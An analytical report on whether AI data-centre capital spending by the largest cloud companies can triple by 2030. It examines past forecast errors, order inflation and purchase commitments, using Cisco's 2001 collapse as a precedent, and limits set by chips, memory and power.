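Wall Street analysts have repeatedly expected a slowdown. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average forecast implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by about 20 per cent during the year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Capex grew by more than 50 per cent in both years. In December 2025 analysts expected the growth rate to fall to 25 per cent by the end of 2026. The rate was 84 per cent in the third quarter.

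Their forecasts for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion within a few weeks in autumn 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) reports that figures compiled by Reuters rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Reuters' January figure is lower than Goldman Sachs' December figure, probably because the two define the group or the spending differently.

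Extrapolating a simple trend gave a better forecast. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended the 70 per cent growth rate in early 2026 and projected capital spending of $770 billion for five companies, more than analysts or the companies themselves expected at the time. Nvidia now puts spending by the five largest hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has published several estimates of the whole market for accelerators. In 2023 it expected sales of $150 billion in 2027, growing by 50 per cent a year, as Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* reports. In December that year it raised the figure to over $400 billion, more than twice its August projection, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023). The Next Platform, a trade publication, said the new number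 seemed "impossibly large". In July 2026, AMD (2026) put the market at about $200 billion in 2025 and $1.4 trillion in 2030. At a constant growth rate, that implies about $435 billion in 2027, so the December 2023 forecast now looks slightly low.

AMD's later figures are harder to compare because their scope changed. Its $500 billion estimate for 2028 covered only accelerators. In November 2025 it estimated over $1 trillion for 2030, but that figure also included ordinary processors and networking, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share*, so part of the doubling came from the broader definition. In September 2026 AMD's finance chief raised the company's broadest estimate for 2030 from about $2 trillion to $2–3 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Spikes 6%*. AMD sells these chips and gains from high expectations, but so far its forecasts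 have been too low.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. Few forecasts at the time were as high. The projection looks right or somewhat low, because Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers alone will probably spend that much in 2027.

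In the table, a negative error means the forecast was too low. Several target years are not over yet, so the fourth column gives the latest estimate where there is no final result.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome or latest estimate ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, hyperscalers in 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | October 2025 | 465 | 730 | −36% |
| Analysts, hyperscalers in 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | December 2025 | 527 | 730 | −28% |
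| Analysts, hyperscalers in 2026 (The Next Web) | January 2026 | 485 | 730 | −34% |
| Four companies' guidance for 2026 (Fitzgerald) | January 2026 | 640 or more | 730 | up to −12% |
| Epoch AI, five companies in 2026 | early 2026 | 770 | nearly 800 | −4% |
| UBS, world AI capex in 2025 | before November 2025 | 375 | 423 | −11% |
| UBS, world AI capex in 2026 | before November 2025 | 500 | over 730 | −32% or worse |
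| UBS, world AI capex in 2026 | November 2025 | 571 | over 730 | −22% or worse |
| AMD, accelerators in 2027 | August 2023 | 150 | about 435 | −66% |
| AMD, accelerators in 2027 | December 2023 | over 400 | about 435 | up to −8% |
| Dell'Oro, world data centres in 2030 | January 2026 | 1,700 | over 3,000 | −43% |
| Aschenbrenner, AI investment in 2027 | June 2024 | 1,000 | 1,000 or more | none, or too low |

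Some of these comparisons are loose. The 2025 outcome for UBS is the bank's own later estimate. The 2026 outcome uses the four hyperscalers' total in place of world AI capex, which leaves out other buyers and includes some non-AI spending. Dell'Oro's error is only the difference between its January and July forecasts for 2030, so the January forecast of $1.7 trillion could still prove right.

Sceptics' forecasts were no more accurate. GII Research sells a market study whose publisher had called the boom a bubble for more than a year and a half. The study's scenarios for 2026 to 2028 ranged from $420 billion to $810 billion and covered more than 20 companies. TrendForce's estimate for 2026 is already $957 billion for only nine companies.

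### Whether past underestimates justify a higher forecast

A forecaster who keeps making the same error should correct for it. Analysts' forecasts stay close to company guidance, and companies have reasons to be cautious about announcing spending they have not yet decided on. While this continues, the next forecast will probably be too low as well. Forecasters of solar power made the same kind of error for years.

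It is hard to judge how far to raise current forecasts to correct for past underestimates. Bank of America estimates that hyperscaler capex could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If that estimate were too low by the same proportion as the December 2025 consensus for 2026, the hyperscalers would spend $1.6 trillion. That would be roughly double their 2026 total or more, and faster growth than in any year since 2020. But analysts have already made much of the correction. They began 2024 and 2025 expecting growth of about 20 per cent, whereas Bank of America's figure for 2027 implies about 45 to 60 per cent, depending on whether the total includes Oracle.

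The errors also provide less evidence than one might expect from their number, because they all come from one boom and most concern the same few companies. Part of the latest miss came from higher memory prices rather than extra machines. Most of the forecasts covered only the next year or so. AMD's 2023 estimates come closest to testing a four-year forecast, and they missed by 8 to 66 per cent, depending on the month.

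A run of underestimates can also come just before a peak. Forecasts based on the latest results are too low while growth speeds up and too high once it slows. For example, a rule that each year's growth will equal the previous year's would have overestimated Vanguard's totals for capex by 11 per cent in 2022 and by 25 per cent in 2023, when spending dipped. It would then have been 38 per cent too low in 2024 and 9 per cent too low in 2025. For 2026 the rule gives $718 billion, within 2 per cent of current guidance. Raising the estimates after a good 2021 would have made the errors in 2022 and 2023 worse.

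A fitted trend line cannot show when investment will next turn, because time is its only input. In S&P Global's account of past investment cycles, the turn comes when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Companies can respond quickly when that happens, and NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that data-centre companies have indicated they may slow spending if necessary.

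The record therefore supports a 2027 forecast somewhat above the analysts' average, since companies have tended to raise their guidance during the year and several have already promised large increases. For 2030, it mainly supports a wider range. Analysts expect almost no growth after 2027, and their record gives little reason to trust that plateau, but three years of errors in one direction don't establish that forecasts for the next three years will be wrong in the same direction.

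## Judging what orders, backlogs and commitments say about future demand

Many investors look at signed contracts because trend lines cannot show when growth will stop. AI labs, cloud companies and chipmakers have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of components and computing that suppliers have not yet delivered. These promises are good evidence about demand in 2027 but much weaker evidence about 2030. Equipment purchases can fall while use of the equipment is still growing, and a shortage gives buyers a reason to order more than they need.

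### Why purchases can fall while use grows

Economists have long explained swings in investment with the accelerator principle, which has nothing to do with the chips of that name. It holds that purchases of equipment depend on how fast its use is growing, not on how much people already use it. A company buys machines to expand its stock and to replace old ones:

purchases = stock at the start of the year × (growth rate of the stock + share replaced)

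Suppose a company has 100 machines, needs 60 per cent more and replaces a fifth of its existing machines each year. It buys 60 + 20 = 80. The next year it starts with 160. If it needs 30 per cent more, it buys 48 + 32 = 80 again, so its supplier's sales stop growing. If it needs only 20 per cent more, it buys 32 + 32 = 64, and the supplier's sales fall by a fifth even though the company now has 192 machines.

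The four hyperscalers are in a similar position. The calculation below uses Vanguard's yearly capex totals up to 2025 and $730 billion for 2026, and assumes everything the companies buy lasts six years. On that basis, their capital stock, valued at the prices they paid, was about $1.20 trillion at the end of 2025 and will grow 53 per cent to $1.83 trillion by the end of 2026. The table shows what they would spend in 2027 if the stock grew at different rates.

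| Growth of the stock in 2027 | Expansion ($ billion) | Replacement ($ billion) | Capex in 2027 ($ billion) | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 970 | 131 | 1,101 | +51% |
| 40% | 732 | 131 | 863 | +18% |
| 33% | 604 | 131 | 735 | +1% |
| 20% | 366 | 131 | 497 | −32% |

The figures are rough because buildings last much longer than six years, but they show how sensitive capex is to a slowdown. Capex would stop growing if the growth of the stock slowed from 53 to 33 per cent, which would still be a boom in most industries.

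Extending the calculation to 2030 shows what a large expansion requires. If capex rose to $1 trillion in 2027 and then by 30 per cent a year to $2.19 trillion in 2030, the stock would quadruple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and would still be growing by 36 per cent in the last year. If capex instead stayed at $1.1 trillion a year from 2027, the answer to the working question would be no, even though the stock would still triple.

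The forecast then depends on how long use keeps growing quickly. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that it would keep doing so because an AI agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user. A shortage also postpones the slowdown in purchases, because companies keep buying to catch up while users want more computing than is installed. Once the companies catch up, those extra purchases end, which makes the fall steeper.

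### How a shortage inflates orders

Orders can also vary more than use because each company in a supply chain sees only the orders of its direct customers. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how small changes in consumers' purchases grow into large changes in orders further up the chain. In one of its examples, Procter & Gamble found that orders for its nappies varied far more than sales in shops.

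Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month and keeps two months' sales in stock. When its sales rise to 110, it orders 110 to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock to 220. Its wholesaler follows the same rule, so it orders 130 to replace what it shipped and 60 more to raise its stock to 260, and the factory receives an order for 190. If sales then stay at 110, the shop orders 110. The wholesaler now needs only 220 units in stock, 40 fewer than it has, so it orders 70. The factory's orders have gone from 100 to 190 to 70, while customers bought 100, 110 and 110.

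Lee and colleagues gave four causes of the effect. Companies base their forecasts on the orders they receive, they order in large batches, they buy early when they expect prices to rise, and they exaggerate their needs when a supplier rations its goods. Rationing matters most in a boom. If two customers each need and order 100 chips from a supplier that can make only 100 in total, and the supplier divides them in proportion to orders, each customer gets 50. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 67. If both order 200, each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 400 chips from customers who need 200. Once it has built enough factories to make 400, its customers cancel half their orders.

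Double ordering is when buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, or order from several suppliers at once. Lee and colleagues noted that it happened with memory chips in the 1980s, when buyers placed the same order with several suppliers and cancelled the others once one delivered. In one example from a research model covered by the trade publication MH&L News, a manufacturer that did not account for duplicate orders built 20 per cent too much capacity. Plambeck, one of the researchers, described the model as stylised. The same mistake could also lead a manufacturer to build too little.

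### Cisco in 2000 and 2001

Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, is the best-known case of a supplier that trusted its orders too much. Its sales grew by 55 per cent in the financial year ending in July 2000. Cisco (2001) said that demand exceeded its expectations through most of 2000, and that it kept adding inventory and capacity to meet it.

Components were scarce, so Cisco ordered them far in advance and signed long-term commitments with its manufacturers and parts makers. It based the quantities on its sales staff's projections. According to a teaching case by the Indian publisher ICMR, those projections were inflated because many customers had also ordered similar equipment from Cisco's competitors, planning to buy from whoever delivered first. Cisco's stock of raw parts rose by more than 300 per cent between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, according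 to the business magazine strategy+business.

Cisco's sales figures showed few signs of trouble, reaching $6.5 billion in the quarter to October 2000 and $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001. Its provisions for unwanted inventory did give a warning. They came to $338 million in six months, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Sales then fell by about 30 per cent in one quarter, to $4.73 billion. Cisco announced 8,500 job cuts and a charge for excess inventory, which came to $2.25 billion. In the same announcement, it said it still expected its part of the industry to grow by 30 to 50 per cent a year in the long term.

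Cisco reported that sales in the quarter of the write-down were only 4 per cent lower than a year earlier. The company had far too many parts because it had bought them for growth that didn't come. Sales had still not recovered in the quarter to October 2001, when Cisco reported $4.4 billion, 32 per cent less than a year earlier.

The charge covered purchase commitments as well as parts in warehouses. Cisco's annual report shows that by July 2001 the company had used $329 million of its reserve for settling these commitments, and that $129 million of the reserve was not needed because the settlements cost less than expected. Parts makers also wrote down inventory, including $270 million at Agere Systems and $260 million at Micron, according to the magazine CFO. Worldwide chip sales in June 2001 were 30.7 per cent lower than a year earlier.

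It isn't clear how much of the fall came from duplicate orders. Cisco blamed the economy and lower spending by telecoms companies and other businesses, which would have hurt it even if every order had been genuine. But the two causes reinforce each other, because customers cancel duplicate orders just as they need less equipment.

### Signs of over-ordering in 2026

Memory makers already suspect that some of their orders are inflated. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have begun to ask customers who the final user is and how much that user really needs, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026). They want to avoid last-minute cancellations of large orders. Maruccia's *System builders are panic-buying memory, and it could spark a chip shortage* reports that computer makers such as Asus and MSI have been stockpiling memory.

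La Opinión also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had reached preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate data centres. Nvidia is also buying memory under long-term contracts, and OpenAI uses Nvidia's systems. If both have reserved memory for the same future machines, the memory makers are counting some of that demand twice, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they have.

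Applications to connect to Britain's electricity grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, and data-centre projects accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of the increase, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a technology executive. Developers have good reason to apply early and for more capacity than they need, because they could lose their place if they wait. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has proposed charging commitment fees and asking developers to prove that they are ready to build.

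The evidence for accelerators is more mixed. Cloud companies put Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into use about a month after receiving them, Tom's Hardware reports, so they don't seem to be stockpiling them. Amazon had planned to install more than a million Nvidia GPUs from 2026, then agreed to take another two million in Nvidia's 2027 and 2028 financial years, according to Primary Ignition's *Nvidia Fiscal 2028 Revenue Forecast Stuns Wall Street With 70% Growth Pledge* (2026). Amazon's cloud business is probably large enough to use them. Duplicate orders are also harder to place than they were for Cisco's customers, because one supplier dominates the accelerator market.

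However, Nvidia's customers have a reason to order early. Nvidia has honored the prices in existing orders even as its costs rose, and it plans to charge more in its next financial year. Customers can also request more chips than they need without going to a rival, as in the rationing example. Fast installation is evidence that customers want the chips they have received, but not that they will want all the chips they have requested.

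### What the companies have promised to buy

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for future goods, capacity or leases. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew nearly eightfold in a year, while its quarterly revenue doubled. The figures for October 2025 and January 2026 come from Fortune (2026), and the later ones from Tom's Hardware.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Revenue in the quarter ($ billion) | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
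|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 68.1 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 81.6 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 96.2 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 115.8 | 3.4 |

Most of the latest increase came from memory contracts that run for several years, and memory has become much more expensive. Longer contracts and higher prices both raise the total without adding to next year's chip output, so the total does not mean that Nvidia plans to make eight times as many chips.

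Of the $390 billion, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), $92 billion in fiscal 2029, and only $26 billion, or 7 per cent, later. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, has pointed to supply agreements that run to the end of the decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. But the amounts for those years are so small that they provide almost no evidence about 2030. Nvidia will certainly order more for those years than it has committed to so far.

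Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* puts Nvidia's total obligations at $518 billion, including $102 billion for cloud services and data-centre leases. Tom's Hardware gives $540 billion, apparently because it adds guarantees and leaves out some of those contracts.

Alphabet has larger commitments. Its management, quoted by Fitzgerald, said that at the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. The $924 billion is about 4.6 times what Alphabet expects to invest in 2026, but it covers several years and includes energy and goods for resale as well as equipment. Spread evenly over five years, it would be $185 billion a year, slightly less than Alphabet's expected capex in 2026. The commitments make a collapse in Alphabet's spending less likely, but they are compatible with no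 growth. Alphabet will also buy things it has not yet contracted for, so the $185 billion is closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

AI labs have made commitments on the same scale. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in purchase contracts and leases, almost all for computing, including deals with Amazon and Google, according to Financial Express. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, so Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly.

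The labs' commitments are part of the cloud companies' backlogs. Primary Ignition reports that in August Kress put the whole cloud industry's backlog at over $2 trillion. Microsoft's backlog is about a third of that. At the pace the company expected in July, it would bring in roughly $200 billion in the first year.

### How one contract becomes several companies' demand

Adding these figures together would count the same demand more than once. When Anthropic agrees to rent computing from Google, Anthropic reports a purchase commitment and Google reports a backlog. Google then orders chips, memory and electricity to provide the service. Those orders add to Google's own purchase commitments, and its suppliers record them as future sales.

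The table follows an imaginary contract in which a lab agrees to pay a cloud company $100 billion over several years. The cloud company spends half of this on Nvidia systems, and Nvidia spends 27.5 per cent of its revenue on parts and manufacturing, in line with the profit margin it expects for fiscal 2028.

| Company | What it reports | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Purchase commitment | 100 |
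| Cloud company | Backlog | 100 |
| Cloud company | Purchase commitment | 50 |
| Nvidia | Orders | 50 |
| Nvidia | Supply commitment | 14 |
| Chip and memory makers | Orders | 14 |

The six entries add up to $328 billion, but the lab will pay only $100 billion, and it has to earn that money from its users or raise it from investors. Every other entry depends on that payment. If the lab cannot pay, the cloud company loses its backlog but still owes Nvidia $50 billion, unless it can cancel.

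The same lab may also sign with several cloud companies to get enough computing. Each company then orders chips to meet what looks like a separate source of demand. Agreement between the backlogs of Amazon, Google and Microsoft is therefore weaker evidence of future demand than it would be if they had different customers.

### How firm the promises are

The companies publish the size of their commitments but disclose much less about what canceling or postponing them would cost. The memory makers' fear of last-minute cancellations suggests that at least some buyers can cancel at little cost. Cisco's settlements show that even a binding commitment can cost less than its face value, because a supplier may accept less to keep a customer. A penalty in a contract with a lab is also worth little if the lab has run out of money.

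Much of the backlog depends on two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments would be nearly half of the industry's $2 trillion backlog if all of it were owed to cloud companies. The real share must be smaller, because some of the commitments are leases and because the industry's backlog was over $2 trillion and has probably grown since August.

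Nvidia depends on the labs less directly. Kress expected them to bring in about a quarter of its business in the following year, according to Gerut, which would be about $185 billion in fiscal 2028. She argued that Nvidia could sell the chips to others if a lab changed its plans, because many customers can use the same systems. This is a good argument if one lab loses customers to another, since the winner would need the computing that the loser gave up. It is much weaker if users spend less on AI than all the labs expected, because the labs would then cut their orders at the same time, and the cloud companies that might have taken the chips would have spare capacity.

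### Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028

Nvidia's sales forecast makes it possible to compare its commitments with what it expects to sell. In August 2026 the company predicted that revenue would grow by about 70 per cent in fiscal 2028, while analysts expected about 45 per cent. In November it raised the forecast to about 75 per cent. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the first two quarters of fiscal 2027, followed by $115.8 billion, and expects about $130 billion in the last. The rest is arithmetic:

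- fiscal 2027 revenue = 81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130 = about $424 billion
- fiscal 2028 revenue = 424 × 1.75 = about $741 billion
- fiscal 2028 cost of goods = 741 × (1 − 0.725) = about $204 billion

The last line uses a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) of 72.5 per cent, the middle of Nvidia's forecast of 72 to 73 per cent. Nvidia's supply commitments for the same year are $203 billion, about as much as it would need to meet its sales forecast.

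The match is partly luck, because the cost of goods includes parts Nvidia already has in stock, and some of the parts it buys late in fiscal 2028 will go into systems it sells the year after. It will also sign more contracts before the year ends. Even so, Nvidia has clearly backed its forecast with money.

However, Nvidia based the forecast on the supply it could get, so the forecast would be expected to match the supply contracts, and the match is not independent evidence of demand. Kress called the forecast a "supply-constrained outlook" on the August call, according to Statementdog's transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, also notes that the number is not a forecast of demand.

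Nvidia can also make these commitments without being very sure that customers will buy. At a margin of 72.5 per cent, a product that sells for $100 contains parts that cost $27.50. Nvidia gains $72.50 if the product sells and loses $27.50 if it doesn't and the parts are worthless. Ordering one more set of parts is worthwhile as long as the chance of a sale is above 27.5 per cent. Unsold parts usually keep some value, which lowers that threshold. Nvidia probably thinks a sale is much more likely than this, but its commitments alone do not prove it. Its public forecast is somewhat stronger evidence, because missing it would damage the company's standing with investors.

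Nvidia could also survive overestimating demand. If its revenue grew by 30 per cent in fiscal 2028 instead of 75 per cent, to about $551 billion, it would need only about $151 billion of supply and would have contracted for $52 billion too much. That excess would be about 9 per cent of the year's sales, close to Cisco's inventory charge of about 10 per cent of sales in fiscal 2001. But Cisco made a loss that year, while Nvidia made $77.5 billion of operating profit in its latest quarter alone, more than the entire excess. The suppliers that build new factories for Nvidia's orders would find such a mistake harder to absorb. SK hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in the memory downturn of 2023, and TechRadar reports that memory makers are now expanding in stages.

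Kress based her account of demand on customers' forecasts, which she said in August pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's growth in the following year, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Predicts AI-Fueled Sales Surge Will Extend Into 2028*. Gerut reports that Huang also described demand as growing much faster than 70 per cent. Both may be right, but customers' forecasts during a shortage are the kind of information that misled Cisco. Customers who expect Nvidia to ration its chips have little reason to give a low forecast.

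While the shortage lasts, Nvidia's sales don't show whether customers are exaggerating their orders. If customers order twice as many chips as last year and Nvidia can supply only 75 per cent more, its revenue grows by 75 per cent whether they want all the chips they ordered or really want only 80 per cent more than last year. The difference will become visible only when supply catches up with orders, and by then Nvidia and its suppliers will have paid for much of the extra capacity.

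## Checking whether chips, memory, power and buildings can be supplied

The hyperscalers can triple their spending by 2030 only if suppliers sell them far more equipment and power, or charge far more for them. At the end of 2026, advanced chips, memory, and the packaging that joins them are all scarce, but chipmakers' plans would allow a large expansion. Electricity is more likely to be the limit by 2030, because tripling spending would probably require much more of it than energy forecasters expect.

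### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC makes the processors for most leading accelerators. In October 2026 it raised its revenue growth forecast for the year to 44 per cent and kept its capital spending budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In January it had forecast about 30 per cent growth and $52–56 billion of capital spending. Analysts expect it to spend $75 billion on average in 2027, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

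Some of that money pays for higher prices. TSMC attributed the July increase in its budget partly to inflation in tools and construction, as 魏 reported in *〈台積電法說〉二度上調全年展望、加碼美國投資 九大重點一文看懂* (2026). But the company is also building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with four or five normally, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

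TSMC expects in 2027 to more than double the yearly capacity of its newest process, 2-nanometre. It is also adding four factories for the older 3-nanometre process, where AI demand has caused a shortage. One in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Taiwan and one in Japan should follow in 2028.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Repeating an existing process is much quicker. TSMC announced the second of the Taiwanese factories in October 2026 and plans volume production there by mid-2028, less than two years later. It has not set a timetable for the full $265 billion it has promised to invest in Arizona, where Wei said the schedule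 would depend on the market.

In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At 57 per cent a year, revenue would rise 9.5-fold. If it doubled in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow another 2.4-fold by 2029 to meet the forecast, or about 34 per cent a year. That is close to the 32 per cent a year that a threefold rise in capex requires, so wafer supply does not rule out a large expansion.

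Advanced packaging joins processors and memory in one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is widely used for accelerators. In July the company reported a large gap between demand and supply. It welcomed a rival technology from Intel because it would let customers finish more of the wafers TSMC makes. TSMC spends about 10 to 20 per cent of its capex on packaging, testing and mask making, or $6–13 billion in 2026.

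Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that packaging made up slightly over 10 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and that the company expected a share in the low teens in 2026. Combined with 44 per cent growth in total revenue, that implies packaging revenue grows by roughly 70 per cent. According to NOWnews' *台積電法說會今登場！2027年營收拚增4成、CoWoS擴產受矚* (2026), Reuters reported in October that demand for packaging still exceeded capacity and that the shortage was delaying shipments of AI chips.

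High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data faster than ordinary memory can. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix make it. Each accelerator will probably need more of it over time. TSMC plans to offer a package in 2028 that holds up to 20 stacks and covers about 2.5 times the area of its largest current one (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, 2026). HBM also competes with accelerators for factory space, because the chip at the bottom of some stacks uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

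The memory makers' profits suggest that the shortage is severe. According to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／產業景氣風向球…台積電法說會提了什麼？* (2026), Wei said he envied their gross margin of 86 per cent but was happy with TSMC's 68 per cent. Memory makers are expanding only in stages, and a new memory factory takes years to build, so the supply of HBM is less certain than that of TSMC's wafers.

All these factories need chipmaking machines, the most advanced of which come from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay on lead times that delivery takes 12 to 18 months, and that installing the machines and getting them to work well brings the total to about two years. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October it described the supply of machines as tight, but said it had prepared for this with its suppliers. It is also converting older machines from its 5-nanometre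 process to add 3-nanometre capacity without waiting for new ones.

### Buildings and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and a very large one up to three. Actual build times vary more widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years.

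Large power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build, and waiting for parts can add to that. In 2025 buyers commonly waited several years for a large gas turbine and two years or more for a large transformer, which changes the voltage between the grid and the data centre. Connecting to the grid can also take years. The length of the queue is a poor guide to how much will be built because it can include speculative applications, as it does in Britain.

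Sources disagree about whether power is already the main constraint. In January TSMC said that its cloud customers had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that its own wafers were the bottleneck. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), published in March, called power the primary constraint. TSMC has since sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, and reported in October that the results were good. It has a strong reason to check carefully, because customers with unused chips would eventually order fewer. But its customers are the largest cloud companies, which secure power more easily than smaller developers.

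Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that power and chip manufacturing would limit the size of training runs possible by 2030 more than data or communication delays would. Within chip manufacturing, it identified packaging and HBM as the main constraints. Two years later, both are scarce. The biggest change is the price of memory, which has risen enough to alter the hyperscalers' budgets.

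### Converting the working question into gigawatts

To find out which input would limit a large expansion, a forecaster can convert dollars into gigawatts:

new capacity in gigawatts = capex × share spent on new data-centre capacity ÷ cost per gigawatt

A threefold rise would bring capex to $2.19 trillion in 2030. About a fifth of that would probably add no data-centre capacity. Amazon's spending outside its cloud division made up 13 per cent of the four companies' total between July and September 2026. Replacing servers bought in 2024 would take about another 7 per cent in 2030, and the replacements can use the existing power supply. That leaves $1.75 trillion to add capacity.

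S&P Global put the cost of a gigawatt at $25–30 billion as of September 2025, excluding custom chips such as Google's. That figure is too low for the newest systems, since Nvidia alone expects to earn about $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin. If servers and networking make up 65 per cent of the total, as they do at Alphabet, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems costs about $60 billion.

The average cost per gigawatt in 2026 is lower, because companies are also installing older systems and their own cheaper chips. Microsoft added one gigawatt between April and June, and its forecast for the year and results for other quarters imply capex of about $43 billion in that period. This is only a rough check on the cost per gigawatt, because some of that money paid for later capacity and some of the gigawatt may have been leased. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the four companies would add about 13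 gigawatts in 2026.

The table shows how much they would have to add in 2030 for capex of $2.19 trillion.

| Cost per gigawatt in 2030 ($ billion) | New capacity in 2030 (gigawatts) | Multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58 | 4.5 |
| 45 | 39 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 29 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 22 | 1.7 |

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. A terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 108 in 2030. If data centres draw 70 per cent of their full capacity on average, the increase of 53 gigawatts requires about 76 gigawatts of new capacity, or 15 a year.

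In a large expansion, the four hyperscalers alone would need more capacity than the IEA's projection allows for all the world's data centres. If their capex grew at a steady rate from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.19 trillion in 2030, it would total about $6.2 trillion over the four years. At $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 82 gigawatts, compared with 76 gigawatts over five years in the IEA's projection.

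The projection may be too low, however, and it is not a physical limit. The four companies appear to be adding 13 gigawatts in 2026, so the world is probably already adding more than 15. At $60 billion per gigawatt, a large expansion would still require builders to more than double their yearly additions by 2030, even if energy forecasters are underestimating construction. Builders would have to order most of the turbines and transformers for that capacity by 2027 or 2028.

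Capex depends as much on the cost per gigawatt as on the number of gigawatts. If the four companies added the same capacity in 2030 as in 2026 but paid $60 billion per gigawatt instead of $45 billion, their capex would rise by a third, to about $970 billion. A power shortage therefore limits spending less than one might expect, because a company with a fixed power supply has a strong incentive to fill it with the most efficient chips, which are also the most expensive.

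Goldman Sachs used a supply-based model and forecast a smaller expansion. Wang and Chen report that the bank's forecast for AI-related capex is about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. If capex grew at a constant rate between those years, it would be about $1.4 trillion in 2030, or 1.8 times its 2026 level.

Chips and memory therefore appear to be the limit in 2026 and 2027, when much of the new factory capacity is still under construction. Power is more likely to be the limit by 2029 or 2030. This order is uncertain, mainly because memory makers' plans are harder to assess than TSMC's. If HBM production fell behind wafers and packaging, memory would remain the limit for longer.

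### How much of the growth is price

In April 2026 Microsoft attributed $25 billion, or 13 per cent, of its $190 billion capital spending forecast for the year to higher memory prices (余, *〈財報〉微軟雲端成長僅小勝、記憶體漲價影響全年資本支出 盤後震盪走低*, 2026). Amazon also attributed its July increase of $20 billion, or 9 per cent of its $220 billion plan, mainly to memory.

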